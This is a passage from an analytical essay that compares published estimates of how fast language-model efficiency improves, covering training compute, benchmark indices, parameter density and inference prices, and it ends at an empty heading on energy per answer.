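Measured progress can depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer and then never changes its methods, but increases its training compute fivefold a year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by a factor of 5^0.33, or about 1.7, every year, while its efficiency relative to its own first transformer stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at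 twice that of ordinary transformers.

A doubling time therefore needs to be stated with a compute budget and a reference model. The eight-month figure from the statistical fit describes a period when training compute was growing fast, and it partly reflects that growth. Forecasters who apply it to a period of slower compute growth are likely to overestimate efficiency gains.

### Steven Byrnes's five kinds of progress

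The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes builds on these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026. Byrnes sorts the gains into five groups:

- Improvements to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the correction of the Kaplan rule, Byrnes guesses that these have added less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
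- Methods that let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers them important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular hardware, which hit a ceiling because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including material written by paid experts and text generated by stronger models.
- Changes that do not fit an efficiency measure well, such as training models to reason at length.

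Byrnes's essay challenges the apparent agreement among estimates of 3-fold to 4-fold efficiency gains a year. Byrnes attributes Ho and colleagues' figure mainly to scale dependence. The 4-fold figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the combined effect of many "compute multipliers". Seven years at that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for a period when every leading model was a transformer.

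Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, buy more chips, drop to 40% utilisation because of communication delays, and then rewrite its software to get back to 60%. The engineers could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips as extra compute would be counting the same improvement twice.

This may be right, but it is a guess about how Amodei counts. One reader objected that Amodei was estimating the current rate, which could be faster than the average over the past seven years because many more researchers now work on the problem. Byrnes doubts the rate has changed that much, since the easiest improvements should have come first, but acknowledges having no experience training language models.

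As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides this roughly 600-fold fall over seven years into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from data. Byrnes chose several of these factors by judgement, so they show only that the account can be made to fit the total.

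Byrnes changed the essay in response to some replies. One reader listed the share of theoretical chip capacity that large training runs used, which was 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 and between 38% and 55% for several runs since 2022. Byrnes had allowed for up to a 20-fold gain from optimisations, and rewrote that part to say that much of the optimisation work only keeps this share from falling as clusters grow.

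The same reader counted more than 40 published innovations, many from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six. One of the paper's authors replied that most of the important omissions date from after mid-2023, when the periods covered by their study and Ho and colleagues' study end.

Gundlach has since found signs that the paper missed some of the efficiency gains made in the period it covers. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach calculates that compute efficiency at this task, with the data held fixed, improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. That rate implies a 6.77-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.85-fold from the paper's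 ablations. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only on this task, but Gundlach thinks the paper probably also left out some real innovations. The speedrun's gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so they do not seem to depend much on scale.

Researchers also can't run ablations on methods they don't know about. The reader who counted 40 innovations noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained this. The reader took it as evidence of better methods, while Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to DeepMind's methods and data.

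### Old recipes, new data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the gains. Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has almost the same design as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement to training data that covers the tested skills much more closely, and proposes testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

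In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined published model recipes with public data sets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare losses, because a model's loss depends on how closely its training data resembles the test text. At the largest budget, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

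Patel and Han describe the data and recipe gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings, however, overlap heavily. If they multiplied, they would total about 44-fold from 2019 to 2025, but the measured combined rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over those six years.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes the gain from better data look larger. Modern filters tend to keep educational text, and the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 data set, probably because little of that material helps with such questions. Gundlach interprets GPT-2 replications as showing that data quality contributed a 2-fold to 4-fold gain over a similar period, with further gains from using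 the data better, for instance by repeating it fewer times.

Patel and Han's largest runs used about a hundred times as much compute as the biggest LSTM experiments, but less than a thousandth of the compute for which Gundlach and colleagues made their estimates. Newer training recipes may look worse at this scale than they should, because several changes since 2019 were meant to keep very large training runs stable, and small models hardly need them.

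Retraining experiments may overstate the gains from better data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on raw and filtered web text. Their main comparison applied five filters to a pool of about 670 million tokens, and the strictest kept only 2.1% of it. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered sets than on the full pool. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the full pool than on any of the filtered sets. Large models could also benefit from extra documents whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled.

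These experiments test the case where compute is plentiful and text is scarce, so they do not show that filtering is already useless at the frontier. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire 240-trillion-token web collection without filtering could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any laboratory has used. The best filter becomes less strict well before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that small training runs do best on the top 3% of documents, and predicts that runs of 10²³ FLOP will do best on the top 10% of one collection and the top 30% of another.

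## Training compute needed to match a benchmark score

Outsiders can measure benchmark scores for any model they can use, and these scores reflect gains from reasoning training, many of which a model's loss on a text would miss. Retraining experiments and statistical fits to published losses provide little information about the frontier models released since 2023, whose developers rarely publish a loss on a shared text.

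A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Strong recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Many benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so measuring a long-term trend requires combining several.

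### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

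A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by e^α, where α is the slope, which is a factor of about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

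Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. This works because several models may take both an easy test and a hard one. Their results show how much harder one test is than the other, so models that took only one of them can be placed on the same scale. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information, so a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

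The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI equates to four months.

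The index can also be compared with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

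Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, and uses it to check whether its models are improving faster than before. The AECI uses the same statistical method, and most of its roughly 300 models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score especially uncertain.

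### The Rosetta Stone estimate

A capability score does not by itself reveal how much compute better methods save. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, takes that further step. The researchers fitted an early version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It used a different scale, on which one unit is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

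C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the previous year's capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

To separate k from b, the researchers estimated k within three families of Meta models. The four models in each family share methods and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the required compute fell about sixfold a year, which means efficiency doubled every 4.6 months.

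| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The intervals together range from no progress to 50× a year. The researchers trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least because they can't explain why extra compute helped that family so little. The other two families alone would give a rate of 4× or 5× a year.

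Other analyses of the same data gave different rates. Estimating k from all the models at once lowered the rate for frontier models to 2.7×, probably because this approach counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. A regression on both compute and date gave 20×. The main estimate also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict.

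They also compared models directly by sorting them into narrow bands of capability. In each band, they identified the first model and any later ones that had used less compute than all those before them. They fitted a line to each band where at least three models qualified. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute needed fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of 10×.

They considered this check less reliable than the main estimate and gave an example of how it can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

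### Scher's lines through the most efficient models

Aaron Scher of MIRI thinks the direct comparison deserves more weight because it can use many more models than the main Rosetta Stone estimate, which gets k from only 12. Scher's December 2025 analysis takes training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those rated confident or likely. Its capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks.

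Scher set thresholds at every five points on the index. For each threshold, Scher listed the models that reached it, ordered them by release date, and kept only the first model and each later one that used less compute than all the models before it. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time then gives a rate of progress.

| Minimum score | Models reaching it | Record-setters | Period | Annual fall in compute |
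|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb–Sep 2025 | 30,000× |

GPT-4, which scores 21.5, was the first model to reach the threshold of 20, in March 2023. Fifty more models followed, and seven of them each used less training compute than any earlier model that had reached the threshold, the last in July 2025. The trend line through GPT-4 and those seven models falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed fell about 8.6-fold a year, halving every 3.9 months. On this trend, it fell about 150-fold over the 28 months.

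GPT-4 is also the first point on the lines for scores of 5, 10 and 15, because the data contain almost no weaker models from before 2023. It scores far above those thresholds, which makes the lines steeper than they should be.

The median rate is 16× a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. The median includes three higher thresholds with very few record-setters. Scher's weighted average leaves those out and comes to 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months. Removing the last row of the table, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the weighted average to about 25×.

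### How far to trust the steepest figures

The trend line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher acknowledges, training methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. The line also covers less than seven months, so extrapolating it to a full year magnifies any error.

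One critic argued that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that any developer who later matches them looks very efficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without both models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the results, but still thought it significant that one or two models could change the average so much. Both agreed that missing data on closed models is a weakness. For example, OpenAI's o1 might well have been the first model on the trend line for a score of 45, with less compute than Grok 3, but there is no good estimate of the compute it used.

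Errors in the compute estimates matter more here than in most studies because the method picks out the lowest values. A model whose compute is underestimated can set a false record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries, which Scher found and corrected by hand. Restricting the data to the most confident estimates gave a median of 13× and a weighted average of 47×, but the rates for individual thresholds ranged from 1.2× to 19,000×.

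The lines are also not independent. Three lines in the table end on the same day in July 2025 and four on the same day in September, probably with the same model in each case. One model trained with unusually little compute, or one bad estimate, can steepen several lines at once.

Later models are also more likely to have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, or on the test questions themselves. Scher accepts both as limitations. The index includes tasks that require models to use software tools, which hardly anyone was training them to do in 2023. Scher replies that people care most about the tasks they use AI for now, but concedes that this is a different question from how fast the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls.

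To test whether training targeted at specific benchmarks inflates scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares benchmarks on which a leading developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models did better on the reported ones by 0.12 units, or less than three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that targeted training does not explain most of the measured gains, although the test would miss any tuning to the general style of benchmark questions.

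The disagreement about distillation is more about definitions. The Rosetta Stone paper left out models thought to have learned from stronger ones. Scher kept them, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, and outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. Including distilled models made little difference to the Rosetta Stone estimate, which was about 5× with them.

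Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As a test, Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach the same score with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13×. They disagreed much more about the method than about the likely result. Scher also treats falling prices as weak evidence for a lower rate. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

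### How much reasoning models explain

Reasoning models complicate all these comparisons because they use more compute each time they answer. In Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about one eleventh of the training compute and scores higher, which corresponds to a gain of about 46× a year. But it generated seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and Scher estimates that running it cost about 11 times as much.

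Scher does not consider this a serious problem because most tasks cost little in absolute terms, and cites a study in which a working cyberattack cost about $24 to develop. The critic replies that cost matters for the hardest tasks that are worth paying an AI to do.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how many times GPT-4o's pre-training compute would have been needed to match o1, the first reasoning model, without reasoning training. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. The result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was around 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.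 The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Ho and Berg then tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and they assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Each effect contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would combine a roughly threefold gain from each. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain from training also requires more computation per answer.

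A tenfold gain is enough to explain some of Scher's lines but not others. The line for a score of 20 covers 28 months, over which a tenfold gain comes to 2.7× a year. Dividing the measured 8.6× a year by 2.7 leaves 3.2×, close to the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training up to 2023. But on the lines for 35 and 40, the compute needed falls 26-fold and 17-fold a year. Both lines start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so the arrival of reasoning training can't account for most of the fall. More compute-efficient ways of teaching small models to reason might, including distillation from larger reasoning models.

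The gain also varies by task. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, but hardly better at creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. The largest gains were in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. The ECI's growth rate nearly doubled around the time reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

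Expressing the gains from reasoning as saved compute is debatable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reasoning among the changes that do not fit an efficiency measure well. Ho and Berg partly agree, conceding that when the gain is very large, the equivalent pre-training run is purely hypothetical because there isn't enough text for it.

### Why catching up is faster than advancing

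Distillation is one reason catch-up progress is faster than frontier progress, as Ho explains in Epoch AI's February 2026 guide, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Studies usually count only the compute used to train the final model, not the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. A distilled model such as DistilBERT therefore looks like a large efficiency gain, even though it is no better than the larger model.

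Ho doubts that distillation explains all of the progress, since studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress. The guide also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Given the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models, this implies that the training compute needed for a given score fell by 2× to 5× a year. Another estimate in the guide, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

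Ho's best guess of 10× a year is higher than these because it is meant to include all of post-training, on which there is little public data. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress includes no newer estimate of the overall rate.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured both kinds of progress with one data set in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, an MIT study also from February. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures progress shared across the field. Between the first period, centred on spring 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5,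 or about 3.5× a year.

The least training compute used to reach a modest fixed score fell much faster. Over roughly two years, it fell 50-fold among ten major developers (about 7× a year) and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included (about 90× a year). The researchers attribute the gains among major developers about equally to shared progress and to developers' private methods.

Part of the difference probably comes from looking only at the models that needed the least training compute. After allowing for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. With that much variation, the lowest compute among 80 models will usually be much lower than the lowest among ten. The record low would therefore keep falling as developers released more models, even if the typical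 model did not improve. The same is true of Scher's lines.

Mertens and colleagues credit 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. That share is probably too high. Their best early model is Llama 2 70B, although the much stronger GPT-4 was already available. Compute rises nearly 5,000-fold in less than two years between Llama 2 70B and their best later model. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured for frontier models, it would have risen less than 25-fold. The estimate of shared progress draws on all 809 models, so it depends much less on these two. It is a better guide than the 16× to 60× range to what a frontier laboratory gains each year from methods that spread across the field, although it leaves out the laboratory's own unpublished improvements.

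## Falling prices and shrinking models

The cost of running a model depends largely on how much computation each token takes, how many tokens the model writes and what the chips cost. Outsiders can estimate some of this without training details, because developers of open-weight models disclose parameter counts and companies that sell access to models post their prices. Researchers have fitted trends to both.

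### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much performance models get from each parameter. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, compared each model with a family of reference models. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. Its capability density is its effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

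The researchers trained only six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters. Models this small mostly guess at benchmark questions, so their scores reveal little about how performance grows with size. The researchers therefore got from parameters to scores in two steps. The first predicts the loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula without the irreducible loss. L is the model's error in predicting the right answers to benchmark questions, including worked solutions that GPT-4o wrote for them. The second step predicts the score S from that loss. In slightly rearranged notation:

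S = d + c/(1 + e^(k(L − m)))

As the loss rises, the score falls along an S-shaped curve from a ceiling of d + c to a floor of d, the score from guessing. The score is halfway between the two when L = m, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The researchers fitted this curve to larger models from their own MiniCPM-3 series, which score well above chance. To find a density, they run both steps backwards, from score to loss to parameters, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

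This example uses invented constants. An 8-billion-parameter model scores 62.5% on a test where guessing earns 25%. That score is halfway between guessing and perfect, so the model's loss equals m, say 0.40. Suppose the data term b/D^β contributes 0.20 at 1 trillion tokens. The remaining 0.20 must equal a/N^α. If a is 0.40, α is 0.25 and N is in billions, then N^0.25 = 2 and N = 16. The effective size is 16 billion parameters, and the density is 16/8 = 2.

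Small errors in the score produce large errors in the density. With k set at 10, a score of 66.2% gives a loss of 0.38, an effective size of 24 billion parameters and a density of 3. An increase of less than four percentage points in the score has therefore raised the density by half.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached at each date. The slope was 0.0073 a day, so maximum density doubled every ln 2/0.0073 = 95 days. The preprint's headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding the slope to 0.007. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, had 35% as many parameters as Mistral-7B, released 127 days earlier, and roughly matched its performance. Its density was therefore about 2.9 times as high, compared with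 the 2.5 times predicted by the trend.

The published version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, this version covers 51 open models, and maximum density doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025. That is 10.8× a year, close to the preprint's headline figure of 12.4×, though both estimates come from the same team.

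### What density counts as progress

The choice of reference family affects both the densities and their growth rate. A family that needed twice as many parameters for every score would double all densities without changing the growth rate. But if a family improved more slowly with size, each gain in score would correspond to a larger proportional increase in parameters, and density would appear to grow faster. The reference models are also far smaller than most of the models they are used to measure, so most densities rely on extrapolation. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3 even though the reference models were trained on its training corpus, so a high density does not require better data. Longer training or an error in the extrapolation could explain the result.

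Longer training raises a model's measured density because the method compares every model with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better training sets. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes much less compute to run than the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1, but by the formula C ≈ 6ND it took more to train, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 5.5 × 10²³. Density growth is therefore a poor estimate of algorithmic progress in training.

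The line also passes only through record holders, so like Scher's lines it can rise simply because developers release more models. One of the densest models in the preprint, Gemma-2-9B, was distilled from the larger Gemma-2-27B, and density does not account for the training of that larger model. But distillation does not guarantee high density. Of the compressed models tested, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect the others fell short because developers trained them too briefly.

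Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total but uses 13 billion for each token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation it needs. Calculating density from one count instead of the other changes the result by a factor of 22, which equals more than 15 months of growth on the densing trend.

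Contamination is harder to measure. The researchers left out instruction-tuned models because their training data may resemble the tests, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix such data into pre-training. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which gives some idea of how large the problem could be. If developers of small models have tuned them more heavily to public tests each year, part of the measured growth in density comes from that tuning rather than from greater capability.

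### Small models still know less

Later work also suggests that progress has been fast on some tasks and almost absent on others. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used scores from more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a fixed average score fell about tenfold in a year, close to the densing rate. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best recent 13-billion-parameter models can reach about 94% on hard mathematics problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge.

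*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct test on newer models. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months on this test, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.0.

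Li calls this a falsification of the densing law, which goes too far. Li chose questions that better methods should not help with, and fitted the average model where Xiao and colleagues fitted the best. On ordinary benchmarks, Li's own data show rapid gains at fixed size:

| Benchmark | Models | Gain at fixed size (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
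| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Developers have learned to fit much more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but not noticeably more facts. A doubling time measured on mathematics and coding tests is therefore little help in predicting how small a model with broad knowledge can become, though this matters less if the model can search the web. Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its knowledge better than the parameters it uses per token, so such models save computation but still need enough memory for all their parameters.

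### The price of a fixed score

Price trends can be measured for closed models too. For its 2025 study *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Epoch AI took a model's benchmark score, such as GPT-4's on GPQA Diamond, and listed each later model that matched it at a new lowest price per token. It then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices to calculate the annual rate of decline.

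GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Phi 4, which scored higher, cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27× a year. A line fitted to all six models that set record low prices gives a fall of 40× a year. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×.

Prices fell most slowly for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test and fastest for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The GPT-4o trend is based on four models released within seven months. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. It also suspects that tuning models to benchmarks has become more common since 2024, which would make cheap models look better than they are.

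The price of a typical token falls much more slowly than this. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones, which is equivalent to falls of 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Models within each tier also improve each year, and Epoch AI's method counts that improvement as a further price cut.

### How the estimate comes down to threefold

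*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model that writes more tokens counts as more expensive. The researchers multiplied token counts by the lowest price available at each date from April 2024 to November 2025. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then fitted the logarithm of cost to score and date. At a fixed score, cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

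The researchers partly attribute the gap from Epoch AI's median to unusually fast price drops in the market's early days. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in Epoch AI's median from 50× to 200× when data from before 2024 was excluded. Differences in coverage seem a better explanation. The MIT fits use almost ten times as many models per benchmark and include reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out because they generate so many tokens.

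To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. Prices for open models fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. Chips got about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance, so the researchers divided both rates by 1.43 (1/0.7) to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining yearly improvement is 3.2× on GPQA Diamond and 3.3× on AIME. At the GPQA Diamond rate, efficiency doubles about every seven months, with a 90% interval of four to 19 months.

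This result depends heavily on leaving out models that were poor value when they appeared. With all open models included, the adjusted rate is 1.9× a year on AIME and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond, where efficiency got slightly worse. The researchers defend the restriction by arguing that buyers choose the cheapest adequate model, while developers of the others may have wanted speed or other abilities. Threefold is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast the best-value models improve, but it does not describe the average new model.

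### Dividing up one price fall

The AIME figures allow a rough breakdown of a large price fall. If a set of tasks costs $100 at the start of the year, it costs $8.60 after an 11.7-fold fall.

| Source of the fall | Factor | Cost afterwards | Share of log fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower margins and more competition | 2.49× | $40 | 37% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | $28 | 15% |
| Smaller models (assumed) | 2.00× | $14 | 28% |
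| Other technical gains | 1.64× | $8.60 | 20% |

The first factor is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open ones, 11.7/4.7. The second is the hardware adjustment. Dividing both out leaves 3.28×, and we can't tell from prices alone how much of that comes from smaller models. If the number of parameters used per token halves, as assumed in the table, 1.64× remains for everything else, such as faster serving software and shorter answers.

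Even the estimated rows are uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the same division gives a competition factor of 1.15, or 9% of the fall in log price. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had lowered prices. Closed models might also have become cheaper because their developers found better methods that open developers lacked, in which case the first row includes some technical progress.

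The last two rows are not pure efficiency gains either, because developers can make inference cheaper by using more compute in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A forecaster who multiplies the full price trend by a separate trend in training compute may therefore count some of that training compute twice.

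The hardware factor may not hold for 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of the year and kept rising in the second. If the hardware that runs models now costs more, the price of using a model will fall more slowly than the underlying technology improves.

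### Energy per answer

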